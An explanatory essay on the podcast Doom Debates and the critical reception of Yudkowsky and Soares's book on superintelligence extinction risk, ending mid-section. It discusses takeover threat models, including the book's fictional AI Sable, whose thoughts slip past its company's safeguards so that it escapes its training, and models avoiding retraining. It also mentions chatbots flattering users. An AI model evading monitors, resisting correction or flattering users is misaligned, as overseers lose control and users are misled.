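# Doom Debates on "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies" and its critics

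## The book's argument and the launch-week broadcasts

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that Yudkowsky founded. It is about superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms humans at nearly every mental task, including planning and research. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that if anyone builds superintelligence with present methods, it will kill every human. The book came out on 16 September 2025 and became a New York Times bestseller. According to Harvard Law School's *A Conversation with Nate Soares* (2026), the New Yorker and the Guardian named it among the best books of the year, and speakers cited it in the US Congress and the House of Lords.

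Doom Debates is a YouTube show and podcast on the same danger. Its host, Liron Shapira, is a software entrepreneur who has read Yudkowsky since 2007. He explained in *Liron Frame Fellowship Talk* that he started the show in mid-2024. Most of his guests come on to argue with him. He promoted the book when it appeared and defended it against reviewers and guests into 2026. Two terms come up constantly in those exchanges. Alignment means getting an AI to pursue the goals its makers intend. P(doom) is a person's estimate of the probability that AI causes human extinction or a comparable catastrophe.

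### The argument in five steps

Yudkowsky and Soares reach their conclusion through a chain of claims:

1. Developers grow modern AI; they do not design it. Engineers write a training procedure, which adjusts billions of numbers until the system's outputs score well. Nobody picks the individual numbers, and nobody can reliably read off from them what the system will try to do. The authors call their chapter on this "Grown, Not Crafted".
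2. Training does not reliably instil the goals that developers intend. It rewards good behaviour during training, and many different goals can produce the same good behaviour there.
3. A superintelligence with other goals would defeat humanity. It would not have to hate anyone. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more energy and materials, and without people who might switch the system off. The publisher's summary, which the organisers of *San Diego book club for If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* reprinted, promises a contest that "wouldn't even be close".
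4. Humanity cannot repeat the first attempt. If the first system able to kill everyone has the wrong goals, no one survives to correct it.
5. Governments must therefore stop the development of superintelligence by international agreement. Bateman and Soares (2025), in *Will AI Kill Us All?*, discuss how the United States, China and other countries could band together to do it.

The second step relies on an analogy with evolution. Natural selection favoured whatever spread genes, and for most of human history a desire for sex did that well enough. Then people invented contraception but kept the desire. Yudkowsky and Soares similarly expect that an AI system can score well in training while acquiring drives that conflict with the developers' purpose later, once it has options it never had in training. The analogy shows that such a mismatch can happen, but not how often. Unlike natural selection,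 developers can also inspect a model, retrain it and deliberately choose its training examples, so the step needs further support from the behaviour of real trained systems.

The fourth step is the first-try problem. Developers can practise on weaker systems, but a weak system has no chance of seizing control, so its good behaviour is poor evidence of how a system that could seize control would behave. Shapira's favourite comparison for this kind of work is the James Webb Space Telescope, which had to unfold correctly in space on the first attempt. He used it in an interview with the podcaster Donal O'Doherty, which Doom Debates republished in November 2025, to argue that people can reason well about things they cannot fully test. But the telescope worked, and first tries can succeed when engineers understand the physics. The book's pessimism depends on there being no comparable theory of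 trained minds.

Shapira calls the whole chain of claims the Doom Train, and he asks guests at which stop they get off.

### Why Shapira says 50%

Shapira describes himself as a Yudkowskian. He told O'Doherty that he agrees with 95% of what Yudkowsky writes, yet his own P(doom) is about 50%. The shared opinions behind the 95% figure include many about how to reason, whereas P(doom) is a forecast. He gave the 50% figure in his debate with the economist Robin Hanson, *Robin Hanson and Liron Shapira Debate AI X-Risk*, where he called his position "similar to Eliezer's". He still held that estimate in 2026, when he gave the interview *Living with a 50% P(Doom)*.

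The forecast also differs in form from the book's title, which is a conditional: *if* anyone builds it. P(doom) has no "if" in it. Leaving aside catastrophes from weaker AI, the two fit together like this:

P(doom) = P(someone builds it) × P(everyone dies, given that someone builds it)

A person who is 95% sure of the title can have a P(doom) of 50% only if they also think there is a 47% chance that nobody builds superintelligence in the period in question. For someone who is 90% sure that somebody will build it, a P(doom) of 50% implies a risk of only about 56% once it exists, which is a much weaker claim than "everyone dies".

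Shapira's other statements put him nearer the second person. In *Will AI Actually Destroy Humanity?*, a set of debates from June 2026, he began his case by claiming that "godlike" superintelligence is coming soon. If he expects it to arrive, most of the missing 50 points must come from doubt about whether it would be fatal.

Shapira does not talk like someone with that doubt. On 24 April 2026, in a broadcast he published as *Live Q&A*, a viewer called 50% a cop-out and asked for a substantive model of what would happen. Shapira replied that his model comes down to the title of the book. He argued that humans dominate other animals because of their brains, and said he sees no reason to think that the human brain is the top of the scale. This supports the third step but gives no reason to stop at 50%. Someone whose model is the book's title ought either to go higher or to explain why nobody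 will build superintelligent AI.

Later in the broadcast Shapira turned to what his chapter list calls the "IABIED claim", after the initials of the title. In his paraphrase, humanity does not survive if it builds superintelligence with anything like today's tools, architecture or understanding. Language models first learn to predict text, and developers then use rewards to train them towards helpful behaviour. A viewer named Will supposed that people who accept the book must expect the preferences from the first stage to override those from the second. Shapira declined to claim that much. He takes "it" in the title to mean any system that steers outcomes better than humans do, whether or not it is a language model. He compared such a system to a GPS whose road is the universe. He expects that somebody will enter a bad destination, by accident or on purpose, and that the off switch will not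 work.

That version is broader than the book's and gives critics less to test. Yudkowsky and Soares say the bad goal comes from training, while Shapira says it could also come from a careless or malicious user. In the same broadcast, he granted for argument's sake that alignment to the operator succeeds. Many people would then hold something like a magic wand, and he thinks their conflicting spells would wreck the world anyway. He repeated the claim in his June 2026 case, where he called the equilibrium lethal even with aligned superintelligence. Shapira therefore describes more routes to catastrophe than the book's argument needs, but he gives catastrophe a lower probability than the book does.

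### A sales campaign and a debate show

MIRI ran the official publicity. Its *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies release day* (2025) described 18 months of mostly behind-the-scenes effort and asked supporters for contacts at media venues, podcasts and YouTube channels. Shapira ran his own campaign alongside it. His *Get ready for LAUNCH WEEK!!!* announced an interview with Yudkowsky for Monday 15 September and a three-hour "unofficial" launch party for the next day.

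He was openly campaigning for sales as well as hosting debate. Under the heading "BUY THE BOOK!!!" he told his audience to order it that week, because the New York Times would be checking, and to get friends, family and coworkers to do the same. He said the show's mission was to lower P(doom) "by convincing the average person that AI is urgently life-threatening". This doesn't count against his arguments, but it helps explain how he interviewed the author.

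### The Yudkowsky interview

The conversation runs for almost two and a half hours. Shapira posted the transcript on LessWrong, the forum Yudkowsky founded, as *Interview with Eliezer Yudkowsky on Rationality* (2025). He introduced his guest as "the most important thinker of our time". The first 48 minutes are mostly biography and lessons in reasoning, and after that they discuss the danger from AI.

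Some of the early material bears on the book's second step. Yudkowsky recalled that in 2000 he wanted superintelligence as soon as possible because he thought anything very smart would automatically be very nice. He now separates beliefs from preferences. If several highly competent AIs examined their own code and rewrote it until they approved of themselves, he expects nearly all of them would agree that trees are made of atoms, since an AI with false beliefs predicts badly and has a reason to fix them. He sees no similar reason for their preferences to converge. One AI might steer the galaxy towards happy lives and another towards tiny molecular spirals, and neither would find an error in itself.

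Shapira then asked whether Yudkowsky owed the public an update, given that impressive AI had arrived and everyone was still alive. Yudkowsky admitted he was surprised, since fifteen years earlier he would have expected machines to write code before they could hold a conversation. But he uses the "it" of the book's title to mean an AI that can develop powerful new technology from scratch, or one that can build such an AI, and GPT-4 was neither. His example of such technology was a redesigned tree that reproduces faster than real trees and launches small armies of mosquitoes. That sounds absurd, but he backed it with a serious argument that a blade of grass is already a solar-powered factory that copies itself, and that evolution has left stronger materials and tighter designs unused. Survival so far is therefore what he would expect whether or not he is right. His reply is consistent, but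 it also means that ordinary experience with AI can provide little evidence against his view until very late.

Yudkowsky's main criticism of the companies was aimed at their plan to have AI solve alignment. OpenAI had announced a team for this in 2023 with a four-year deadline, and the team no longer existed. Yudkowsky objected that developers could not check the AI's work. They train a system by approving good answers and rejecting bad ones, so they get good work only where they can tell the two apart. They cannot test a scheme for surviving superintelligence and then reject it if it fails, because everyone would be dead. Shapira raised a reply he attributes to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that nobody will solve the problem at a whiteboard, so companies have to release systems and deal with what happens. Yudkowsky compared this to a medieval alchemist who cannot work out which potions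 are safe and so keeps injecting people, except that here everyone on the planet gets the dose at once. He argued that failing to solve the problem in theory does not make trial and error any more likely to succeed.

The fifth step received the most practical detail. In Shapira's summary of Yudkowsky's proposal, chip makers would sell only to a limited number of monitored data centres, many countries would post observers there, and operators would log every job. A few nuclear powers would have to agree to it first. Yudkowsky insisted that the agreement must deal with rogue states. If North Korea gathered 100,000 AI chips, for example, the allies would warn it that they would destroy the site with a conventional strike, and would do so if it ignored them. For leaders less sure of the danger, he described a weaker measure, an "off switch", which would put all the chips in monitored data centres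 and allow more kinds of work while keeping the power to halt it.

He was less certain about narrow AI, such as a system that models human cells to find drugs. He said that training a system on a narrow task does not guarantee that its abilities will stay narrow, because general intelligence may be the easiest way to do the task. He thought that he or the alignment researcher Paul Christiano might be able to supervise such a project safely, and that Google DeepMind might be able to build it. He would not trust Altman or Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, with the same job. Allowing such exceptions makes a total ban less simple, because somebody has to judge which projects are narrow and whom to believe. Yudkowsky saw this difficulty and said that political leaders could reasonably refuse all such exceptions.

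Shapira did not press Yudkowsky very hard, and the sharpest correction in the interview came from Yudkowsky. Shapira had argued that the risk is high because there is a lot of room above human intelligence and the world's infrastructure is not secure. Yudkowsky remarked that this list was missing a fairly prominent item, the claim that superintelligences by default end up wanting to hurt people and that preventing this is hard. "You got me," Shapira said. The omission matters because Shapira's two points alone do not explain why a powerful technology would attack a vulnerable world.

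Several LessWrong readers found the praise excessive, and Shapira answered that such readers were probably a small part of his target audience. One commenter called the interview "perhaps a bit too consensual" and asked why Yudkowsky had not changed his mind at all, given that current AIs have turned out far easier to align than people expected in the 2000s. Yudkowsky had touched on this in the interview. He dismissed "alignment by default", the view that ordinary training will probably produce AI that is safe enough, because chatbots now do things they would themselves call wrong. He cited users whom ChatGPT had apparently helped into psychosis. Shapira agreed and moved on, so nobody argued the other side. The same commenter pointed out that the two men disagreed more than they seemed to, since Yudkowsky puts the chance of doom at about 95% and Shapira at about 50%. Another replied that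 a person can be unsure without having a counterargument. That may well be Shapira's position, but he never raised the difference with Yudkowsky.

### The launch party

Shapira promised a more varied group of guests for 16 September. Two of those he announced were clearly not aligned with the book: Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist whom he billed as a "famous AGI skeptic", and Roon, the pseudonym of an OpenAI employee. He also named Emmett Shear, the co-founder of Twitch and briefly OpenAI's interim chief executive; the AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy; the science communicator and poker champion Liv Boeree; the journalist Robert Wright; the LessWrong writer Roko Mijic; the podcaster John Sherman; and Holly Elmore, who runs the protest group PauseAI US. He hinted that there would be others. Wright questioned Shapira about the book on his own podcast that October.

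The advance guest list is weak evidence of who attended, but published clips show Shear, Elmore and the MIT physicist Max Tegmark, who was not on the list, at the party. All three shared the book's alarm. Elmore spent her conversation criticising other people in AI safety. Tegmark, who had endorsed the book as "the most important book of the decade", criticised the AI companies in a four-minute clip that Shapira (2025) published as *Max Tegmark Says It's Time To Protest Against AI Companies*.

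Tegmark set out his own policy two months later, when he returned to the show for the debate *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball*. He argued for a ban on superintelligence until there is strong public support and a scientific consensus that developers can build it safely and controllably. His proposal is close to the book's fifth step but adds conditions for lifting the ban.

Shear accepts the book's warning but is building AI anyway. In his endorsement, he credits Yudkowsky and Soares with showing why the "current path toward ever-more-powerful AIs is extremely dangerous". In the notes to the twelve-minute conversation *Ex-OpenAI CEO Says AI Labs Are Making a HUGE Mistake*, Shapira (2025) writes that Shear disagrees on some points and hopes to do better with a different approach at his company, Softmax. Shear explained the approach at greater length in *Emmett Shear on Building AI That Actually Cares*,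 an interview for the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z). He thinks the whole project of controlling and steering AI is fatally flawed. He proposes "organic alignment" instead, which means teaching AI systems to care about people the way people care about one another, so that they can refuse harmful requests. Softmax tests the idea in simulations with many interacting agents.

Shapira doubts that Shear's plan will work. He had already spent nearly two hours going through one of Shear's talks point by point in Doom Debates' *Emmett Shear (OpenAI Ex-Interim-CEO)'s New “Softmax” AI Alignment Plan* (2025), and after the party he referred listeners to that episode for his reasons. By the book's reasoning, an agent that cooperates in a simulation has no chance of overpowering its makers, so its behaviour there is little evidence of what a superintelligence would do, and Shear's method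 faces the first-try problem like any other. The plan does address one of Shapira's own worries, that many people will have AIs that obey them like magic wands. An AI that can refuse would be an improvement, if somebody can build one.

Marcus disagrees with the book the most. Four months before the launch, he debated Shapira in *Gary Marcus vs. Liron Shapira* (Shapira, 2025), where he put P(doom) under 1% and Shapira put it at about 50%. He disagrees with the book about extinction, but he does not defend the AI companies. He testified beside Altman at a 2023 Senate hearing on AI oversight, and in 2024 he published *Taming Silicon Valley*, on how to make the technology serve the public. His attendance at the party on 16 September is unconfirmed, as is anything he may have said there, so the May debate is the nearest record of his view at the time of the launch.

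## Reviewers who shared the worry but faulted the book

Some of the book's harshest reviewers already believed that AI might destroy humanity. On 27 September 2025, eleven days after the book's publication, Shapira and Holly Elmore of PauseAI US went through the reviews in Doom Debates' *Are We A Circular Firing Squad?* (2025). According to the chapter times, they spent 22 minutes on the philosopher Will MacAskill, ten on Clara Collier of the magazine Asterisk, and between two and six each on the physicist Michael Nielsen, Emmett Shear, the New York Times and Vox. They then spent 70 minutes on a different complaint, that people who agreed about the danger had not rallied behind the book.

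The chapter list gives the names of the reviews but not what anyone said about them, so there is no way to check how Shapira replied. It shows only that the reviews by Nielsen, Shear, the Times and Vox came up. MacAskill and Collier argued their objections in writing, and others answered them in writing.

### MacAskill on the ban

MacAskill helped found effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how money and effort can do the most good. In his review, he called the risk of an AI takeover "enormously important", but he found the book disappointing and its arguments worse than he had expected. Rob Bensinger, who works in communications at MIRI, answered him in *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and much of the dispute that followed was about the book's fifth step, the international ban.

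MacAskill had three objections to a ban, in a paragraph that readers quoted in the LessWrong discussion of Bensinger's reply. He thought a ban was extremely unlikely. He thought a badly designed one could do harm, because stopping the leading companies would give slower ones time to catch up, and more companies would then be racing if development resumed before anyone had solved alignment. He also thought it distracted from technical and political work that people could start now.

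Bensinger took this to mean that MacAskill was basically content with how things were going, but MacAskill replied that he was not. He defends the view that the risk of takeover is somewhere between 1% and 40%, and his own estimate is 1–10%. (Shapira's 50% is much closer to 40% than to Yudkowsky's 95%.) He wants what he calls an "everything and the kitchen sink" approach, with many measures that each help a bit, including ways to slow AI down at the critical time. He supports government monitoring of computing power. He expects that once AI fully automates AI research, three to five years of progress will happen in one, and he gives a 10–20% chance to a much larger acceleration. For now he leans slightly towards faster development, partly because society would wake up to the problem sooner, though he says he flip-flops on this.

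MacAskill also thought that promoting the book might do harm. People might neglect the easier measures, concentrate AI development in so few hands that a human could use it to seize power, or decide that a decades-long ban will never happen and give up. His example was one conversation with someone who took the risk very seriously and was rich enough to double charitable spending on AI safety. This person had come to equate "AI safety" with "stop AI development", thought that idea was dumb, and would not fund AI safety work. MacAskill guessed that Yudkowsky's 2023 TIME article was a big part of the reason.

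The deeper disagreement is about how much present work can achieve. Bensinger wrote that Yudkowsky and Soares consider it insufficient, not irrelevant. MacAskill asked how anyone could be so sure, since researchers may get help from AI systems and may gain time by restricting AIs they don't trust or making deals with them. One reader asked in return why anyone should be confident that all this *would* be enough.

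That is a good reply if the question is whether to stop, because people can refuse to gamble with everyone's life without being certain of disaster. But it does not support the title, which requires near-certainty that the work will fail. Bensinger came close to accepting this in a later exchange with Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety group Redwood Research. He said that MIRI cares far more about whether governments should step in than about whether the risk is 20–50% or much higher. Shlegeris answered that the authors had chosen to centre the book on the stronger claim, so reviewers could reasonably respond to it.

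### Collier and the sudden jump

Clara Collier (2025), in *More Was Possible*, says that she too worries seriously about superintelligence, but that Yudkowsky and Soares make a worse case for their view than Yudkowsky's old blog posts did. She especially criticises their treatment of fast takeoff, the belief that AI will go rapidly and sharply from subhuman to superhuman at most intellectual tasks. By her count it gets two sentences in the introduction and no defence, yet she thinks the first-try problem depends on it. She argues that if AI improves gradually, today's systems will have enough in common with later ones for people to learn from them, so humanity will have more than one try.

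She also accuses Yudkowsky and Soares of using evidence only when it suits them. In 2006 Yudkowsky assumed that programmers would write an AI by hand, and he expected its values to warp as it rewrote itself. He and Soares now reach the same conclusion from the fact that developers grow AI. She asks why the book spends a chapter on how people make AI today if superintelligence is dangerous however they make it. If the method does matter, she argues, some facts about it are reassuring. Developers train these systems on human writing, and when chatbots have harmed people, the motives have not looked alien. Chatbots flatter users, for instance, because flattery keeps people engaged and makes money.

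Finally, she criticises the proposal to make it illegal to own more than eight of the best AI chips of 2024 without international monitoring. She reports that mainstream safety organisations see this as unworkable and ruinous for the world economy. She thinks readers who share the general worry can't simply set the proposal aside, because it follows from the authors' particular beliefs. The authors expect a single AI that no other system can monitor or counter, and that can improve its own code so well that it hardly needs more hardware.

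Max Harms (2025), in *Contra Collier on IABIED*, replies to most of these points. Harms, an alignment researcher, mentions that several AIs take off in parallel in his 2016 novel *Crystal Society*. He says Yudkowsky and Soares's argument doesn't need a single AI either, and he quotes a passage where they imagine thousands of them. He notes that eight chips cost more than $200,000, so few private owners would notice the rule, and that existing chatbots could keep running. Forgoing new AI might slow economic growth, but that is not an economic collapse.

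On takeoff, he points out that Yudkowsky and Soares deliberately wrote a scenario in which the AI cannot improve itself much until after humans have lost power. He compares superintelligence to an asteroid that astronomers have spotted late. Engineers already know a lot about spacecraft, all of it relevant, but they get only one attempt to deflect the asteroid.

Collier answered him on LessWrong. She changed "FOOM", slang for runaway self-improvement, to "fast takeoff" in her review, but still argued that the book's case requires "a pretty radical discontinuity" between the first truly general AI and earlier systems. Without one, she said, the authors can show that present safety methods might fail, but not that they must. She would have agreed with a book called *If Anyone Builds It, There's an Unacceptably High Chance We Might All Die*. She also doubted that any fixed level of intelligence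 is enough to take over the world. The book's scenario relies heavily on biological engineering, which biologists had told her would take many slow experiments.

The book's scenario partly supports both Collier's criticism and the objection to it. A company called Galvanic leaves an AI named Sable to think for sixteen hours overnight. Sable's thoughts drift into something like a new language, the company's safeguards stop catching them, and Sable finds a way round its training. Collier described this as an AI that wakes up with a new ability and a new desire to escape. Another reader objected that earlier models in the book have already had thoughts about avoiding retraining, and that Sable is only the first one clever enough to succeed. The same reader granted that events move faster in the story than they probably would in reality. A further commenter observed that Collier's point survives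 the correction, because the safeguards do suddenly stop catching Sable's thoughts.

Harms is right that the first-try problem requires only a point after which nobody can correct a mistake. AI can reach that point by improving smoothly, just as a river rising an inch an hour can still top the levee at a particular moment. But smooth progress also means that engineers will have studied a system just short of that point, so Collier can fairly ask why their lessons would fail on the next one.

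The best answer, which also underlies the first-try problem, is that good behaviour from an AI too weak to seize control proves little, so the AI could behave differently after only a small gain in ability. The same answer applies to MacAskill's review. According to a LessWrong reader, one of the review's core arguments was that developers can test models in a wide variety of environments. However, developers cannot safely test a model in the one environment where it really could seize control.

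Harms mentions this possibility, but he calls it a "hard call" whether the first dangerous system will be much like today's. That is reasonable, and it makes near-certainty difficult to defend. If there is a 50% chance that lessons from weaker systems carry over, and alignment always fails when they don't, then a 95% risk of disaster requires that developers who *do* have useful lessons still fail nine times out of ten. Harms imagines Yudkowsky saying much the same, on the grounds that the problem is very hard and civilisation is not up to it. That may be right, but it is a judgement about difficulty that a critic who shares the worry need not accept.

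Shlegeris had made a related point in his own review, *I enjoyed most of IABIED*. He was quite sympathetic to the claim, which Yudkowsky and Soares often make, that everyone dies if someone builds superintelligence *with techniques like today's*. But he objected that they also slip into making the claim without that condition. If progress is gradual, he argued, the people who build superintelligence will have better techniques than today's, and Yudkowsky and Soares need a separate argument that those will fail too.

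### The complaint about missing support

Shapira also answered the critics by objecting to their conduct. He wrote in the episode notes that Yudkowsky could get onto the New York Times bestseller list but not to the top of LessWrong. Shapira blamed the site's community, known as the rationalists, for refusing to turn shared beliefs into public signals. He thought this explained why rationalists with a double-digit P(doom) join AI companies instead of movements to pause AI.

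The phrase "circular firing squad" came from a tweet in which Shapira compared the LessWrong scores of his interview with Yudkowsky (83 points) and Shlegeris's review (152 points). A commenter under *Interview with Eliezer Yudkowsky on Rationality* replied that 83 points from 41 voters was a good score, and that people who enjoy podcasts don't depend on LessWrong to find them. The comparison was odd, since Shapira's own tweet described the review as "tentatively supportive".

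He then tried to supply the missing signal himself with *Statement of Support for "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"*. He wanted to create mutual knowledge, so that members who agreed with the book would know that others did too. He modeled it on a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety in 2023 that called the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. Many leading researchers and executives signed that statement. Supporters were to affirm that the book's thesis was "likely, or at least all-too-plausibly right", that the world would be better off if the book became a bestseller, and that MIRI's work deserved more credit.

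In the version that readers first discussed, Shapira's *We Support If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* gave the thesis as a "terrifyingly high (15%+)" chance that superintelligence would soon kill everyone. One reader called this absurd, because the book plainly claims much more, and asked why he had picked 15% and not 80% or 95%. The same reader put the chance of an AI takeover at 45% and the chance of extinction after a takeover at 30%, which multiply to 13.5%, just below Shapira's threshold. Shapira switched to the book's phrasing but kept "all-too-plausibly", and another reader said they couldn't tell what probability that meant.

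The most persistent opponent in the thread thought the project invited groupthink. If some members sign because others have, more will follow as the list gets longer, and the number will grow without anyone having examined the argument. This reader wanted LessWrong to stay a place "to think, not fight", and said the moderators agreed. Shapira answered that finding out what a community believes is part of thinking. When he asked what would make the post acceptable, the reader proposed a list of direct quotations from the book, with buttons for agreeing, disagreeing or giving a probability. That was close to what Shapira wanted, and he added a poll in the comments. Another reader clicked "agree" but refused to upvote the post, because votes on LessWrong are supposed to reward interesting arguments and good writing.

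As Shapira recalled it in 2026, the site's leaders gave a similar reason. They told him that LessWrong exists to surface new information, and that a new book by Yudkowsky, whose views everyone there knew, contained little of it.

Shapira's side has a good case, because outsiders don't read comment threads about takeoff speeds. A journalist who checks LessWrong and finds mostly criticism may conclude that Yudkowsky's own community rejects him, even though many of its members think extinction is a serious possibility. The 2023 statement worked because it let outsiders see an agreement that already existed. MacAskill accepted part of this criticism. He was somewhat sympathetic to the charge that his review had a "missing mood", and said he was happy to call the current situation crazy. The site's defenders also have a good case, because votes on LessWrong are informative only when people don't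 cast them out of loyalty. If members started voting to show support, a journalist would learn much less from the front page.

Either way, a call for solidarity doesn't answer a criticism of an argument. Whether Collier is wrong about the sudden jump depends on facts about AI, not on how many people sign a statement. Shapira's complaint is fair against someone who wants AI development halted but publishes only quibbles. MacAskill doesn't want the halt, so he wasn't withholding support for something he believed in, and he called the demand to unite instead of disagreeing "a bad road to go down". Many of the critics could have signed a statement as loose as the 15% wording, but signing it would not have endorsed the book's thesis.

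Many in the community did support the book. Collier notes that the bloggers Scott Alexander and Zvi Mowshowitz both recommended it to general readers. In *More Reactions to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Mowshowitz described his own review as highly positive.

### Washington and the airstrikes

The economist Noah Smith, whose newsletter Noahpinion has 441,000 subscribers, made a blunter complaint about method in March 2026. In *This Top Economist's P(Doom) Just Shot Up 10x!* (Shapira, 2026), he described Shapira and Yudkowsky's record of getting governments to act as "nil". He said the two talked to policymakers as they would on LessWrong, and that this "anti-works". When Shapira asked whether Smith was happy about this failure, Smith replied that Shapira wasn't examining why he was failing.

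Smith had just raised his P(doom) from about 1% to about 10% because he imagined an angry teenager telling AI agents to design a virus and order it from a laboratory. The book's argument didn't prompt the change, and he still thinks a superintelligence would have little reason to kill anyone. He said Yudkowsky's focus on alien superintelligence had kept him from considering more likely disasters. Smith is one economist and can't show how Washington reacts, but a message other than the usual one did alarm him.

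"Nil" soon looked too strong. Later in 2026 Elmore returned to the show for *Let's CALL OUT the AI Doom "Enablers" Joining OpenAI & Anthropic* (Shapira, 2026). She said that the book had clearly affected Senator Bernie Sanders, and that she heard every day of people who joined PauseAI after reading it. Both speakers were campaigners for the cause, and a senator's interest falls far short of a treaty. Still, Shapira admitted that the support in Congress had surprised him. In September 2025 he had called it unrealistic to expect another community to rally behind Yudkowsky if LessWrong would not.

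Critics made a more serious charge in April 2026, when they blamed people who warn of extinction for an attack on Sam Altman's house in San Francisco. Someone had thrown a Molotov cocktail at the house while his family was inside, and the attacker had apparently posted a couple of dozen messages on PauseAI's Discord server. Shapira condemned the attack and invited anyone who thought he had called for violence to debate him. John Alioto, an AI engineer who has worked with Microsoft and Google, accepted in *Did Eliezer Yudkowsky Really Call for VIOLENCE?* (Shapira, 2026).

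They argued mainly about Yudkowsky's TIME article, *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut It All Down* (2023), which demanded an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large training runs. Shapira read out the passage in which Yudkowsky tells governments to "be willing to destroy a rogue data center by airstrike". He defends it by arguing that every enforceable law is backed by force, and that a treaty has many possible outcomes, with bombs falling only if somebody breaks the rules and ignores the consequences. He says it is misleading to describe the whole treaty as a call for violence, and that it has nothing to do with a man attacking a house.

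Alioto objected that Shapira has no sound basis for so high a P(doom), and that the policy is reckless anyway because it has no exceptions for allies or for countries that never signed. He asked whether it would mean bombing a data centre under the Kremlin. Shapira asked whether he would accept the policy if he became convinced of the danger. Alioto said no, but his reasons were that he is no expert on military policy and that violent rhetoric backfires. He urged Shapira to be like the astronomer Carl Sagan, who campaigned peacefully against nuclear weapons, and not like the Weather Underground, who planted bombs. The comparison is a good argument against private violence, which Shapira also rejects, but it doesn't address what governments should do about a country that builds dangerous AI regardless.

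But Alioto had a point about the text, because Shapira kept describing strikes on a treaty *violator*, while Yudkowsky's passage is about "a country outside the agreement". A country that never signed the treaty hasn't violated it, so bombing it would be a preventive attack, which Shapira would have to justify by the danger itself. The policy therefore depends much more on the disputed probability than ordinary treaty enforcement does.

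Elmore has fewer doubts about where the effort should go. When she returned in 2026, she had moved from San Francisco to Washington, where PauseAI US now focuses on connecting voters with their representatives. She had already criticized the AI safety community at the launch party, saying in *These Effective Altruists Betrayed Me* (Shapira, 2025) that insiders care more about their reputation in tech circles than about reducing the risk. In 2026 she added that they had always wanted a technical problem they could solve themselves, and that some of them own shares in the AI companies. She called the philosopher Joe Carlsmith a "sellout" for joining Anthropic.

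Shapira rightly pushed back on Elmore's habit of psychoanalysing people, since a bad motive doesn't make an argument wrong. Her better point, which doesn't depend on motives, is that most technical safety researchers either work for an AI company or need a company's permission to study its models. She therefore wants outside regulation before anyone relies on their results.

She compares AI to a speeding train with no brakes and asks why anyone would refuse to stop it first. One answer, in MacAskill's review, is that the trains behind will catch up. A treaty can meet that objection only if it also binds countries that would rather not sign, which is why Yudkowsky included airstrikes.

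## Whether a superintelligence would have harmful goals: Brett Hall and Robert Wright

A treaty backed by airstrikes makes sense only if superintelligence would probably act against people, and reviewers such as MacAskill and Collier at least agreed that it might. Brett Hall, who teaches the physicist David Deutsch's philosophy on his podcast ToKCast, rejects the whole case. He argued with Shapira for more than two and a half hours in a Doom Debates episode released on 10 October 2025. The journalist Robert Wright takes the danger seriously but questions the reasons for expecting it. He interviewed Shapira about the book for his podcast, Nonzero, on 15 October, and Shapira republished the conversation on 23 October.

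The notes for both conversations list subjects and times but not what anyone said, so they aren't enough to confirm how either exchange went. But Deutsch and Hall have explained their view elsewhere, and Shapira has made most of his replies in other episodes.

### Hall's argument

According to Shapira's introduction, Hall agrees with Deutsch on 99.99% of issues, so Deutsch's statements are a good guide to Hall's case. In their view, nobody can put a meaningful probability on an event that depends on knowledge no one has yet, so a figure such as Shapira's 50% is prophecy. Hall and Deutsch also think people are special because people create explanations, which present AI doesn't do. On this view, a machine that could create explanations would be a person, able to criticise its own goals and drop the bad ones, while any other machine would be a tool that people could outwit.

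If Hall is right, nobody will ever face the system Yudkowsky and Soares warn about, one that is brilliant at reaching a goal but never asks whether the goal is worth reaching. His argument contradicts the orthogonality thesis they rely on, the claim that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal.

### Prophecy and probability

The first step goes back to the philosopher Karl Popper. The future depends on what people do, what they do depends on what they know by then, and nobody can know today what people will discover later. The argument appears in Conjectures and Refutations' *Notes on “Superintelligence” by Nick Bostrom* (2016), a hostile commentary on an earlier book about the same danger. Followers of Deutsch still accept predictions that follow from a good explanation, such as the date of an eclipse. Hall seems to connect Popper's argument with Shapira's way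 of reasoning, since the notes to a ToKCast episode that covers Yudkowsky and Soares's book put prophecy, inevitability, induction and Bayesianism in a single chapter.

Shapira calls himself a Bayesian, meaning he thinks people can put probabilities on single events such as the end of a war. He told O'Doherty that events that prediction markets put at 70% happen 70% of the time. In another Doom Debates episode that autumn, he and Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, a former MIRI researcher, discussed the digits of pi. The billionth digit is fixed, but someone who hasn't worked it out can still sensibly give a 50% chance that it is even. So a probability can describe a person's ignorance, and the event need not have happened before.

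That answers the charge that such numbers are meaningless, but it doesn't show that this one is any good. We can trust prediction markets because their forecasts have been checked on thousands of questions. P(doom) concerns a single event with no earlier cases, and if the worst happens, nobody will be left to check the forecast. Shapira's 50% reflects how unsure he is, and it doesn't deserve as much trust as a market price.

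Deutsch's rule also creates a problem for his own side. In *The Deutsch Files III* (Naval, 2024), an interview by Hall and the investor Naval Ravikant, he said that nobody can prove anything about artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he means a machine that thinks as a person does, without a theory of it. Yet according to the notes to another interview, *David Deutsch on AGI, Alignment and Existential Risk*, he thinks AGIs will pose no greater risk than humans, which is also a forecast about machines nobody has built. He can reply that this follows from his explanation of what minds are, but Shapira thinks his own forecast follows from an explanation too. They would have to compare the explanations, and calling a forecast "prophecy" doesn't help them do that.

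### Whether AI creates knowledge

Deutsch thinks that evolution, like people, can create new things. He told Hall and Naval that the pterodactyl's ability to fly existed nowhere until it evolved. But evolution has to proceed by tiny changes, each of which must leave a living animal. People can skip these steps by using explanations. An engineer driving to work can consider making wings out of paper, see why they would fail, and never build the plane. One of Deutsch's favourite examples is a system for deflecting asteroids, which evolution could never produce because impacts come millions of years apart and half a system would be useless in the meantime. In Sana Labs' *David Deutsch*, he says that humans are the only living species able to create explanatory knowledge, although Neanderthals must have had the same ability.

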